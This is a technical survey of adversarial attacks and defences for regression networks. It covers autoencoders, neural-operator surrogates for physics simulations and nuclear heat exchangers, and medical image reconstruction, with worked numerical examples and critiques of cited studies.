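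This is a small case of MaxCut, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Here the inputs are the points and the outputs are the links. *The positive semidefinite Grothendieck problem with rank constraint* (Briët, de Oliveira Filho and Vallentin, 2009) points out that this case of sign choice coincides with MaxCut, which is NP-hard. Finding the worst corner is therefore hard in general even for a purely linear model, which lacks the obstacles that ReLUs create.

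Semidefinite programming can be used to find an approximate answer. The method replaces each sign with a high-dimensional unit vector, which makes the problem tractable, and then converts each vector back into a sign according to which side of a random plane it falls on. Briët and colleagues give the guarantee that the expected squared length of the output change is at least 2/π (64%) of the maximum, which corresponds to about 80% of the maximum length. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms*, prove that guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard.

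The difficulty of finding the worst attack also depends on how the adversary measures damage. If only the largest change in any single output counts, the worst L_∞ attack is easy to find. The adversary picks the row of J with the largest L_1 norm and gives each input change the sign of the corresponding entry in that row. In a colourisation network, however, that attack would target one colour value of one pixel and might leave the rest of the picture almost intact.

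Balda and colleagues rejected semidefinite programming for images because the computation it requires grows with roughly the sixth power of the number of inputs, and they used a greedy rule instead. The rule sorts the columns of J from longest to shortest, gives the first a plus sign, and adds each later column with whichever sign gives the longer running total. For column k, this is the sign of s·J_k, where s is the signed sum of the columns before it.

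The greedy rule can miss the best corner. For a network with three inputs and two outputs whose Jacobian has columns (10, 0), (1, 9) and (6, −6), the rule gives all three a plus sign, for a total of (17, 3) with length 17.3. Reversing the second column gives (15, −15), with length 21.2. The rule can also skip an input when s·J_k is exactly zero, if the program takes the sign of zero to be zero. For diag(3, 1), such a program leaves the second input unchanged and moves the output by 0.3 instead of 0.316.

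Balda and colleagues don't guarantee that the greedy attack is optimal, but a weaker guarantee is easy to derive. If ties count as a plus, each step adds at least ‖J_k‖² to the squared length of the total, so the final squared length is at least the sum of the squared column lengths. Random signs give exactly that sum on average. To first order, then, the greedy attack does at least as well as typical random noise of the same size.

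### Where the tie breaks

Opposite changes do equal damage in this approximation because J(−η) = −Jη, and a vector has the same length as its negative. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) gave only the solution with the plus sign in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, and their later paper added the minus sign. The choice of sign does not affect ‖Jη‖, but it can change the loss considerably.

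When the residual r is not zero, the loss again includes the term 2r·Jη, which changes sign with η. For example, take J = diag(3, 1), an L_2 budget of 0.1 and r = (0.1, 0). The change η = (0.1, 0) moves the residual to (0.4, 0) and raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.16, while the opposite change moves the residual to (−0.2, 0) and raises the loss to only 0.04.

Two changes can still be optimal when the residual is nonzero. For example, r = (0, 0.1) is perpendicular to the direction in which the output moves most easily. The optimal changes are then about (0.099, 0.0125) and (−0.099, 0.0125), which do equal damage but are no longer opposites. Both use a little of the budget to increase the existing error.

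Curvature can make opposite changes do unequal damage even if the prediction is exactly right. Suppose that changing the first input by t moves the first output by 3t + 5t². At t = 0.1 the output rises by 0.35, and at t = −0.1 it falls by 0.25, so the losses are 0.1225 and 0.0625. The 5t² term is positive in both cases, so it makes the rise larger and the fall smaller. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) makes the same two qualifications for networks that imitate physics solvers, where how much the loss grows depends on the current error and nonlinear effects as well as on the top singular vector.

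Curvature matters most along input directions that J maps to zero. Balda and colleagues note that a first-order analysis may not be enough there. Autoencoders have many such directions. An autoencoder that compresses 784 pixels into a code of 30 numbers has a Jacobian with at most 30 non-zero singular values, so at least 754 independent input directions have no first-order effect on its output.

### Attacks on autoencoders and colourisation

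The first attacks on autoencoders, in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016), tried to make the network reconstruct a particular other image. *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes such attacks as possible but much harder than attacks on classifiers. An untargeted attack is less demanding, because any bad reconstruction will do. The "maximum damage" attack in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) maximises the distance between the reconstruction and the original input. A variational autoencoder draws its internal code at random, so the same input gives varying reconstructions. The paper therefore measures robustness by how often the reconstruction stays within a fixed distance of the most likely one, which is a probabilistic form of the output tolerance τ.

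Balda and colleagues tested three networks: an autoencoder that compressed handwritten digits by 96%, another that compressed small colour photographs by 50%, and a network that coloured black-and-white photographs. For each network, they varied the budget and averaged the output quality over 20 random images.

They compared two ways of attacking. The quadratic attack maximises ‖Jη‖ as above, in a single step. It needs the whole Jacobian, which for a colour image of 680 by 480 pixels has nearly a trillion entries. (Under an L_2 budget this obstacle is avoidable, because repeated multiplication by J and its transpose finds v₁, and software can compute those products without storing J.)

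The linear attack instead follows the gradient of the loss. It starts from a random point because the gradient vanishes at zero residual. The two attacks are similar if the network is nearly linear, because the gradient at a starting change η is then proportional to JᵀJη, which points closer to v₁ than η does. With J = diag(3, 1), a start that changes both inputs equally gives a gradient nine times larger for the first input than for the second. Further steps strengthen this bias, and the random start determines which of the two opposite changes the search approaches.

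The attacks were compared with random noise of the same size. For L_2 attacks, the noise had a random direction. For L_∞ attacks, it moved every input up or down by the full budget, and for attacks on a few pixels, it changed randomly chosen pixels. The digit autoencoder removed random noise but not the change made by the quadratic L_∞ attack. The single-step quadratic attack was competitive with repeated linear steps on this network.

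The photograph autoencoder withstood attacks on one pixel, but attacks on 100 pixels, a tenth of the image, damaged its output considerably more than noise did. The colourisation network was the most fragile. Repeated linear steps lowered its output quality by more than 10 decibels (10 decibels is a tenfold rise in mean squared error), although the attacked photographs looked nearly identical to the originals. Balda and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are fairly robust but that other regression networks may not be.

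However, an attack that moves the output further than random noise does is only weak evidence of instability. To first order, random L_2 noise moves the output by ε times the root mean square of the singular values, counting the zeros, while the attack moves it by ε times the largest, σ₁. Suppose the autoencoder with the code of 30 numbers has 30 singular values equal to 1 and 754 equal to 0. It would never enlarge a change, yet the attack would move its output about five times as far as random noise. Compression alone could therefore explain why an autoencoder removes noise but not an attack. σ₁ would have been more informative, but Balda and colleagues don't report it.

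They also limited the quadratic attack to a single step. Once the input has moved, the output no longer matches the target, so the assumption of zero residual fails at the second step even if it held at the first.

### Testing both signs on tabular data

Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, break the tie by running the network itself on all the tied solutions to the Jacobian problem and keeping the one with the largest true error. If the target is unknown, they use the network's prediction on the unperturbed input in its place.

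The method can also keep chosen inputs fixed, such as an airline's name, which an adversary could hardly change by a small amount. The Jacobian problem must then exclude those inputs from the start. For example, if J = diag(3, 1) and the first input is protected, the unrestricted solution is (0.1, 0), and setting its first component to zero leaves no perturbation. Solving the restricted problem instead gives (0, ±0.1), which changes the output by 0.1.

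Gupta and colleagues tested networks that predict a power plant's output, the quality of red wine, the age of abalone and the arrival time of flights. The flight data came from industry and had about 740,000 test records. The table gives average absolute errors for an L_2 budget of 0.1 on normalised inputs and, for comparison, the errors under the most harmful of three kinds of random noise.

| Data | Clean error | Error with noise | Error under attack | Change in prediction under attack |
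|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.0064 | 0.0065 | 0.0103 | 0.0040 |
| Red wine | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Abalone | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.40 | 0.72 |
| Flights | 0.0092 | 0.0096 | 0.0209 | 0.0118 |

The last column measures instability directly, which Nguyen and Raff's experiments did not do. In every row, the attacked error is almost exactly the clean error plus the change in the prediction. This is the |r| + D limit from the linear case, and the attack nearly reaches it because it tests both signs. The opposite change would have lowered the error wherever the residual was more than half the shift. Random noise moved the flight predictions by up to 0.0027 on average but raised the error by only 0.0004, because it often moved them towards the right answer.

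The networks also behaved almost linearly at these budgets. Doubling the budget doubled the change in the flight and power plant predictions, and refining the attack with projected gradient steps improved it only marginally. Attacking eight of the eleven wine features moved the predictions slightly more than attacking all of them, 0.13 against 0.12. An optimal attack with the same budget would do at least as well with all eleven, so either the approximation missed some larger changes or the two budgets were not quite comparable.

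The experiments confirm that testing both signs is useful, but they don't cover the harder problem of many outputs because all four tasks have a single output.

Gupta and colleagues also retrained the networks with spectral normalisation, which limits the largest singular value of every layer and so bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. The change in prediction under attack fell from 0.12 to 0.017 for wine and from 0.72 to 0.23 for abalone, but only from 0.0118 to 0.0091 for flights, and hardly moved for the power plant. These results support the instability explanation, but Gupta and colleagues give no clean errors for the retrained networks, which may predict less well.

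### Autoencoders that look safer than they are

Large singular values make a network easy to damage, but an attack can miss the most damaging inputs if other singular values are very small. A gradient-based attack computes its direction by passing a signal backwards through the layers, multiplying it by each layer's transposed Jacobian. A layer with singular values near zero nearly erases part of the signal. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) argues that this often stops attacks on autoencoders from reaching the worst input, so the models appear more robust than they are.

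This could not hide much damage in a linear network, because changing the input in a direction with almost no gradient would do almost no damage. The problem arises when the network responds more strongly further from the current input, as a ReLU network can when a flat stretch lies next to a steep slope.

Their remedy, called GRILL, changes what the attack maximises. It measures how far the attack has moved the values after each layer, adds up these distances, and multiplies the sum by the distance that the output has moved:

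(output distance) × (sum of the distances after the layers).

By the product rule, the gradient has two parts. One comes from the gradient of the output distance, which may have almost vanished. The other comes from the gradients of the layer distances, scaled by the output distance, and early layers can keep it from vanishing when later layers block the signal. The product is only a proxy for the damage, but the output change caused by any input the attack finds is still a valid lower bound on the worst output change.

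Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues searched for single changes, within L_∞ budgets, that would damage the reconstructions of many images. GRILL's gains over the strongest existing attack were generally larger on models with worse-conditioned layers. On NVAE, which has near-zero singular values throughout, GRILL increased the output distortion by 38% to 57%. On DiffAE, where the poor conditioning was mainly in the last layer of the encoder, the gain was 14% to 16%. On two better-conditioned models, β-VAE and MAE, GRILL had little or no gain.

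Two details weaken the case that vanishing gradients are the only cause. Decoding takes a lot of compute in NVAE and DiffAE, so the existing attacks on them maximised the change in the internal code rather than in the output, and part of GRILL's advantage on these models may come from having a different objective. GRILL also gained up to 13% on a fifth autoencoder, TC-VAE, whose layers were fairly well conditioned.

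GRILL's advantage grew when the researchers added a defence that adjusts the internal code before decoding, and designed both attacks with knowledge of that defence. GRILL then caused up to 102% more distortion than the strongest existing attack on NVAE, and up to 78% more on β-VAE, where it had almost no advantage without the defence.

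## Surrogates for physical simulations, where the right answer changes too

In the experiments so far, the target y stayed fixed while the adversary changed the input. In simulated physics, the target has to change with the input, and a numerical solver can compute the new target for any input the adversary chooses.

Physics solvers handle partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity such as velocity changes over time to how it varies in space. A typical solver divides space into a grid and time into thousands of small steps, which is accurate but slow. A neural operator is a network trained on a solver's results to map an input field, such as the initial state of a fluid, directly to the output field. The Fourier neural operator splits a field into waves and applies learned weights to the low-frequency ones. DeepONet uses one network to encode the input and another to encode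 the position where the output is wanted.

In *Towards Universal Solvers* (Sun, 2025), the solver took 1.84 seconds on a two-dimensional fluid flow and the neural network took 0.02 seconds. A fast stand-in like this network is called a surrogate.

### Three ways to measure damage

Let f be the surrogate and g the solver. An adversary who changes x to x′ could try to maximise any of three quantities:

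- the change from the surrogate's own clean output, |f(x′) − f(x)|
- the distance from the old correct answer, |f(x′) − g(x)|
- the distance from the recomputed correct answer, |f(x′) − g(x′)|

With many outputs, a norm replaces the absolute value. Most of the attacks above use the distance from the old answer, y = g(x), as their objective.

Suppose the surrogate is f(x) = 2.5x, the true function is g(x) = 3x, and the clean input is 1, which an attacker can change by at most 0.1.

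| Objective | Value at x′ = 0.9 | Value at x′ = 1.1 | Worst input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from own output | 0.25 | 0.25 | both |
| Distance from old answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Distance from recomputed answer | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.1 |

The adversary who uses the old answer picks 0.9 and counts an error of 0.75. But the true error there is only 0.45, less than the 0.5 at the clean input, so this attack improved the prediction.

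Of the three objectives, only the distance from the recomputed answer ranks a perfect surrogate above a useless one. The perfect surrogate, f(x) = 3x, would score 0 on that objective but 0.3 on each of the first two. A network that always outputs 3 would get 0 on the first two, despite being useless, and 0.3 on the distance from the recomputed answer.

### The Jacobian of the error

A good surrogate should be as sensitive as the solver it approximates, so a large Jacobian is not in itself a fault. The relevant function is the error, e(x) = f(x) − g(x), whose Jacobian J_e is the surrogate's Jacobian minus the solver's, or 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 in the example. A surrogate that computes 99.5x when the true output is 100x has the same error Jacobian and the same errors, although its output changes about 40 times as much for the same change in input.

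The stronger version of the instability explanation and Nguyen and Raff's nearest-neighbour allowance both assume that networks respond too strongly to small input changes. The surrogate 2.5x responds too weakly, but an attack still increases its error. Attacks here exploit the difference in sensitivity between the surrogate and the simulation, whether the surrogate responds too strongly or too weakly.

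Sun turns this into a measure of robustness. An attack with a small L_2 budget ε can add at most about ε‖J_eᵀe‖ to half the squared error. In the example, this gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the exact increase is 0.026.

Unlike the operator norm of J_e, the measure also depends on the current error. Suppose J_e = diag(3, 1), the current error is (0, 1) and the budget is 0.1. Changing the first input moves the error furthest, by 0.3, but raises the squared error only from 1 to 1.09. Changing the second input moves the error by only 0.1, but in the direction it already points, so the squared error rises to 1.21. Like the loss gradient, the measure is zero where the prediction is exactly right, even if the error grows steeply nearby.

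### Attacks that recompute the right answer

*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, Sun's retitled 2026 revision of the study, compared the objectives on three equations, mainly with Fourier neural operators. Burgers' equation describes waves that steepen into shocks, here along a line of 1,024 points. Darcy flow describes fluid seeping through a porous material. Each cell has one of two permeabilities, and the adversary may switch a limited number of cells from one to the other. The Navier–Stokes equations describe general fluid flow, here on a grid of 256 by 256 points. For these, the surrogate receives the first ten frames of the flow and predicts the next ten, and only the last frame counts towards the loss.

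The table shows the average distance from the recomputed answer after each attack, in units that differ between equations. Burgers has 50 test inputs, and the others have 20 each.

| Equation and budget | Attack on own output | Attack on old answer | Attack on recomputed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, L_2 of 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| Burgers, L_2 of 1 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Darcy, 100 cells | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
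| Darcy, 875 cells | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
| Navier–Stokes, L_2 of 8 | 65 | 60 | 127 |
| Navier–Stokes, L_2 of 64 | 191 | 89 | 325 |

On Burgers' equation, the average loss without any attack was 0.105, so the attacks on the surrogate's own output and on the old answer made the predictions slightly more accurate, as in the example with 2.5x. Someone who tested this surrogate only with those attacks and checked the results against the solver would have concluded that it was robust. But the attack on the recomputed answer increased the loss about sevenfold.

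The search must recompute the answer at every step and also account for how the answer changes with the input, which requires the solver's gradient. When Sun's attack recomputed the answer but ignored that gradient, the loss on Burgers' equation at the largest budget was 0.087, again below the clean loss. The simple example shows why. At x = 1 the surrogate's output of 2.5 is too low, so a search that treats the answer as fixed during each step moves to 0.9 to lower the output further. But the correct answer falls faster than the output, so the error shrinks.

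One Navier–Stokes input that Sun shows had a loss of 34.82 before the attack and 263.9 after it, with a budget of 32. This is fairly typical, since the average over 20 inputs at that budget was 277. Using the full gradient doesn't guarantee the strongest attack. At a budget of 64, an attack that left out part of the solver's gradient reached an average of 330, compared with 325 for the full gradient.

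Sun also examined how isolated the worst inputs are. On Burgers' equation, two search methods found different inputs, with losses of 7.1 and 6.3. Along a path between them on the surface of the ball, the loss stayed above 97% of the lower value at all 17 points checked, so many inputs were almost equally bad. On Navier–Stokes, the same two methods reached losses of 85 and 255, and only one of nine points on the path came within 5% of the higher value. The high-loss region is narrower there, so the choice of search method matters much more.

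### Training on recomputed answers

Sun then used the attacks for adversarial training and measured how much a new attack could raise the loss. For comparison, Sun trained other networks on random input changes, with either the recomputed answers or the original ones as targets.

| Training | Rise on Burgers | Rise on Darcy, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0092 | 9.7 |
| Attacks on own output | 0.0058 | 3.9 |
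| Attacks on old answer | 0.0056 | 3.6 |
| Attacks on recomputed answer | 0.0031 | 1.7 |
| Random changes, recomputed targets | 0.0080 | 4.8 |
| Random changes, old targets | 0.0428 | 3.7 |

On Burgers' equation, training on randomly changed inputs with the original targets made the network more than four times as vulnerable as one trained with no defence. It taught the network to ignore changes it should have responded to. The same procedure did no such harm on Darcy flow.

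A separate test on Burgers' equation exposed each trained network to seven kinds of attack. On inputs like those in the training data, training on random changes with recomputed targets gave the lowest worst-case error, about half that of training on the strongest attack. On unfamiliar kinds of input, training on the strongest attack reduced the worst-case error to about a third of that from training on random changes. Training on random changes is faster, taking about 11 seconds per pass through the training data compared with 178 seconds for the strongest attack.

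In the Darcy results, Jacobian measures of robustness did not always track the damage from attacks. Training on the strongest attack cut that damage by more than 80% but raised the operator norm of the error Jacobian by 85%. Sun's measure, ‖J_eᵀe‖, fell by a third under the same training. After training on the surrogate's own output, however, it rose slightly even though the damage fell by more than half. Both Jacobian measures come from only 25 inputs.

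For Navier–Stokes, computing time limited the training to six rounds. Computing a gradient through the solver requires storing or recomputing the flow's state at each of 4,000 time steps. Sun estimates that one pass through 1,150 training examples takes 21 hours on a single graphics processor, and that 500 passes would take 446 days. After the six rounds, the surrogate was more accurate on 1,015 of 1,442 test datasets, but it was not compared with surrogates trained in other ways.

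### When no solver is affordable

These costs are the best argument for limits on the surrogate alone. By the triangle inequality,

‖e(x′)‖ ≤ ‖e(x)‖ + ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ + ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖.

If physical theory limits how far the true solution can move, a limit on how far the surrogate can move also limits its error, without running the solver again. For the surrogate 2.5x, adding the original error, the surrogate's movement and the true solution's movement gives 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.3 = 1.05, a valid bound but almost twice the true maximum of 0.55. The surrogate's movement can also reveal a fault. In the heat equation, for example, disturbances die away over time, so a surrogate whose output changes ten times as much as its input must be wrong.

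Another option is to check predictions against the equation. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StablePDENet*, train a DeepONet without solver answers. They substitute its prediction into the equation and measure what is left over, which they call the physics residual. For the equation −u″ = a, where a is the input and u the solution, the physics residual is −u″ − a, and a perfect prediction makes it zero everywhere. The changed input also goes into the equation, so the check accounts for the change in the correct answer.

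During training, PGD looks for input changes that raise the physics residual. Some of the attacks limit each input value separately, while others allow only smooth changes built from a few waves. The network then minimises the squared physics residual at the changed input plus a multiple of

(squared change in the physics residual) / (squared size of the input change).

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Huang and colleagues set the multiple so that this sensitivity penalty starts at about 10% of the total.

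The true solution u = 3x satisfies the equation u − 3x = 0. The surrogate 2.5x leaves a physics residual of −0.5x. A penalty on the squared slope of the residual is 0.5² = 0.25 for this surrogate and zero for a perfect one. A penalty on the squared slope of the output would be 2.5² = 6.25 for this surrogate and 3² = 9 for the perfect one, so it would favour the wrong network. Huang and colleagues therefore reject output penalties whenever the true solution is itself sensitive.

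StablePDENet was more accurate under attack than two DeepONets, one trained on the physics residual alone and the other also trained on attacks but without a sensitivity penalty. On clean inputs, it remained competitive with them in some of the tests. Its estimated local Lipschitz constant was also closer to that of the true solution.

A small physics residual guarantees a small error only if the equation is well conditioned. If the equation is 0.01u = x, the true solution is u = 100x, and a prediction that is off by 1 leaves a physics residual of only 0.01. Huang and colleagues therefore assume in their error estimates that small physics residuals imply small errors. They also test the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency and can be badly conditioned, to separate the network's sensitivity from the equation's.

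Sun found that the physics residual was a poor objective for attacks on Darcy flow, where attacks that maximised it reached a loss of about 0.0245 at every budget. Training on those attacks reduced the damage from later attacks by more than half, but training on recomputed answers reduced it much further. Those networks had no sensitivity penalty, so the comparison doesn't test the main idea of StablePDENet. The physics residual also can't be computed for surrogates that predict only the final state, because equations such as Burgers' include the rate of change over time.

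### Surrogates for nuclear equipment

Power plant operators are starting to use surrogates in digital twins, computer models that track a piece of equipment from its sensor readings. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* tests four surrogate designs on a type of heat exchanger studied for advanced reactors. Each surrogate takes 102 numbers that describe the operating conditions and predicts pressure and velocity at 3,977 points. A conventional solver takes 45 to 90 minutes per simulation, while the surrogates take about two milliseconds and have an average relative error of about 1.5%.

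The adversary could replace one, three, five or ten inputs with any values within one standard deviation of the training average. Its search used no gradients, but repeatedly combined and altered a population of candidate changes and kept the most damaging. The largest relative errors it found were between 37% and 63%, depending on the design. The abstract attributes this range to changes in fewer than 1% of the inputs, which would mean one input out of 102. But changing a single input never caused an error above 40%, and the 63% error required changing at least three.

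Random changes within the same limits moved the output by more than 30% in at most 8.7% of cases. For the most vulnerable design with three changed inputs, random changes succeeded in 1% of cases and the gradient-free search in 94.5%. PGD, which follows gradients, succeeded in only 6% of cases in that setting, although it beat the gradient-free search on another design with ten changed inputs.

However, the study measures "error" under attack as the distance from the surrogate's own prediction on the clean input. It never ran the solver on the changed inputs, so an unknown part of the 37% to 63% may be a correct response to different operating conditions. The attack limits let an input near one end of its operating range move across most of that range. Many of the successful single-input attacks changed a quantity that affects the whole flow, so the true flow would have changed too. The comparison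 with random changes can't separate error from correct response, because an accurate surrogate would also respond much more to some changes than to others.

A theorem in the study illustrates the problem. If a surrogate closely matches the true function and its derivatives near some input, it must have nearly the same sensitivity there. An attack can then move the surrogate's output by a fixed amount, however accurate the surrogate becomes. The paper calls this an impossibility result about accuracy and robustness. But the theorem assumes that the surrogate is accurate throughout a neighbourhood of the input, so its output stays close to the recomputed answer at every changed input in that neighbourhood. Accuracy and robustness conflict only if any movement of the output counts as damage.

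### How many inputs matter

The study's effective perturbation dimension describes how a surrogate's sensitivity is spread over its inputs. If sᵢ is the length of the Jacobian's column for input i, the dimension is

(Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ².

It equals 1 if only one input has any effect and 100 if 100 inputs have equal effects. With column lengths of 3 and 1, it is 16/10 = 1.6. If the columns are at right angles and the surrogate is roughly linear, changing only the most influential input does at least 1/√1.6, or 79%, of the damage of changing both. In this example, the share is 3/√10, or 95%.

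| Design | Effective dimension | Average column length | Success with one input | Success with three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.0 | 0.0003 | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.4 | 0.0008 | 17.1% | 94.5% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 | 8.6% | 22.6% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 | 9.4% | 13.1% |

An attack counts as successful here if it moves the output by more than 30%. POD-DeepONet has the most concentrated sensitivity but is not the most affected when three inputs change. The paper attributes this to a second factor, the magnitude of the sensitivity, citing POD-DeepONet's short average column. It also notes that POD-DeepONet builds its output from a fixed set of 32 patterns per variable, which limits how far an attack can distort the output.

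The average column length is a misleading measure of magnitude because almost all of POD-DeepONet's 102 columns are close to zero. Multiplying the average by 102 gives a total length of about 0.03, nearly all of it in one column. For the other designs, the square root of the summed squares, which is the relevant magnitude in the paper's formula, is about 0.04. The designs therefore differ much less in magnitude than in average column length. Concentration alone roughly predicts the results for one changed input, where POD-DeepONet is the most vulnerable. Changing more inputs adds little for POD-DeepONet because its other inputs have almost no effect.

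*Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, measured error against the recomputed answer, but on Burgers' equation instead of the heat exchanger. The adversary could add one smooth bump to the initial state. A standard DeepONet's error rose from 3.27% on clean inputs to 12.15% under attack, so part of the damage in this setting was real. Roy and colleagues argue that the true solution barely moves, because the equation guarantees that small input changes have small effects. But that guarantee doesn't determine how small the effects are, and the largest bump was about 30% to 60% as high as a typical initial state.

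Their defence runs the solver on the damaging inputs that an attack finds and adds the results to the training data. It also passes each input through a small autoencoder meant to filter out the adversary's changes. All the methods they compared used 600 simulations. Training on random bumps with recomputed answers reduced the error under attack to 4.53%, targeted bumps to 1.74%, and targeted bumps with the filter to 0.83%.

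The last figure is probably too low, because the same network had an error of 1.21% on clean inputs. The adversary may choose a bump of height zero, so the worst error under attack cannot be below the clean error on the same inputs. Either the two figures come from different inputs or the search missed the worst bumps.

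## Medical image reconstruction, where the task itself can force instability

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures how strongly each of many wave patterns is present in a slice of the body, and software reconstructs the image from these measurements. According to *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026), a complete scan would take several hours, but a typical scan takes a few minutes because it skips many of the patterns. Computed tomography (CT) can similarly save time and radiation by taking X-rays from fewer angles.

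Reconstruction is a regression problem whose target is the image. In this field, x denotes the image, the matrix A describes the scanner, and the measurements m = Ax are the input to the reconstruction method f. The kernel of A, the set of image changes that leave the measurements unchanged, can be very large. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image with 256 by 256 pixels, or 65,536 unknowns. A scan that takes a quarter as many measurements leaves a kernel of 49,152 dimensions.

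The method has to fill in the missing part from knowledge of what real images look like. Sparse regularisation assumes that real images have a simple structure. Its best-known version, total-variation (TV) minimisation, picks the image that has the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels among those that fit the measurements. A neural network instead learns from earlier scans.

### Two images with almost the same measurements

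Suppose f reconstructs two images, x₁ and x₂, each with an error of at most η in the L_2 norm. By the triangle inequality, the two reconstructions are at least ‖x₁ − x₂‖ − 2η apart. Somewhere between the two sets of measurements, f must therefore stretch changes by a factor of at least

(‖x₁ − x₂‖ − 2η) / ‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖.

This is the core of Gottschling and colleagues' argument, and it holds for any method, with or without a neural network. They also prove that a method is unstable if it reconstructs one image well but does badly on another image whose measurements are nearly the same.

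The measurement matrix A = diag(1, 0.01) records the first pixel of a two-pixel image at full strength and the second at a hundredth of it. The images (0, 0) and (0, 1) differ by 1, but their measurements differ by only 0.01, so a method that recovers both exactly must amplify that difference 100-fold. Allowing an error of 0.1 on each image lowers the minimum amplification to 80-fold, and allowing 0.4 lowers it to 20-fold. With an allowed error of 0.5, the method can return (0, 0.5) for both images, so its output need not depend on the second measurement. Reconstructing this pair more accurately therefore requires a less stable method.

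The kernel of this A contains only zero, but a nonzero kernel causes the same problem. If the scanner skips the second pixel, (0, 0) and (0, 1) have identical measurements, so no method can recover both. The measurements of (0, 0) and (0.01, 1) differ by 0.01, so a method that recovers both must again amplify that difference 100-fold.

An adversary who can change the measurements by 0.01 can turn the first image's measurements into the second's. A method that recovers both images will then return the second, which includes a detail that the patient doesn't have. Researchers call a realistic but false detail a hallucination. The method still inverted the altered measurements correctly, since the exact inverse of A would return the same image.

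### Instability that the task requires and instability that training adds

Whether a method needs this much sensitivity depends on which images can occur. Suppose the two pixels are always equal, so every real image has the form (t, t). The exact inverse, (m₁, 100m₂), still recovers every image, but so does (m₁, m₁), which does not use the weak measurement and amplifies a change in the measurements by at most a factor of √2.

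*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) defines the feasible set as all realistic images that could have produced the given measurements within the noise limit. Because a reconstruction method can't distinguish between these images, its worst error is at least half the largest distance between any two of them. The table compares this unavoidable error with the method's actual error when an adversary may change the measurements by ε = 0.001 in the L_2 norm.

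| Possible images | Method | Clean error | Worst error under attack | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all (s, t) | (m₁, 100m₂) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| only (t, t) | (m₁, 100m₂) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0014 |
| only (t, t) | (m₁, m₁) | 0 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |

The task makes the instability in the first row unavoidable, but the method in the second row is about 70 times as fragile as the task requires.

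Training on noiseless measurements of (t, t) images can't distinguish the last two methods, because both have a loss of zero. If each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the average squared error is 0.01 for the exact inverse and 0.000002 for the stable method, so training on noisy measurements would strongly favour the latter.

Sparse regularisation benefits from the same kind of knowledge. Its guarantees apply when A satisfies conditions which ensure that if two images with a simple structure have nearly equal measurements, the images are nearly equal too. Gottschling and colleagues accept that their theorems generally don't apply to such methods under these conditions.

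The kernel argument also doesn't determine where the steep stretch lies between the two images. If (0, 0) and (0, 1) were the only possible images, a method could return whichever fits the measurements better and resist every change smaller than 0.005. Changes of 0.005 can make the two images' measurements identical, and any method is then wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

### A stable method can invent details too

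A method that always sets the second pixel to 1 is perfectly stable in that pixel. It recovers (0, 1) but adds a false detail to (0, 0). Gottschling and colleagues prove a general form of this result. Suppose a detail changes the measurements by at most δ, and a method with Lipschitz constant L recovers an image containing the detail to within δ. Given the measurements of the same image without the detail, the method still returns the image with the detail, to within (1 + 2L)δ. For example, if δ = 0.01 and L = 1, the method adds a false detail of size 1 with an error of at most 0.03.

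They demonstrated this by training a network to recover a brain image with a thumb and a Mickey Mouse figure added. The simulated scan took 20% of the measurements. The Mickey Mouse lay in the kernel, while the thumb changed the measurements considerably. When they gave the network the measurements of the plain brain, it added the Mickey Mouse but not the thumb.

Iagaru and colleagues prove a related result about details that are small relative to the size of the feasible set. A method that responds too little to changes in the measurements will transfer some of these details to images that lack them. Low sensitivity alone is therefore a poor measure of safety in this task.

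### The experiments that started the dispute

The theory followed experiments by Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), who tested six networks in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*. They searched for tiny harmful changes, added small details such as letters and card symbols, and supplied more measurements than each network had trained on.

| Network | Scan | Tiny harmful changes | Added details | More measurements |
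|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% of measurements | severe damage | recovered | not tested |
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% | severe damage | recovered | better images |
| MRI-VN | MRI with 15 coils, 15% | severe damage | partly lost | no improvement |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% | no result given | blurred | worse images |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 angles | moderate damage | no result given | worse images |
| Ell 50 | CT, 50 angles | no result given | lost | worse images |

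To find a harmful image change r, they used gradient ascent from a random start to maximise

½‖f(A(x + r)) − p‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖².

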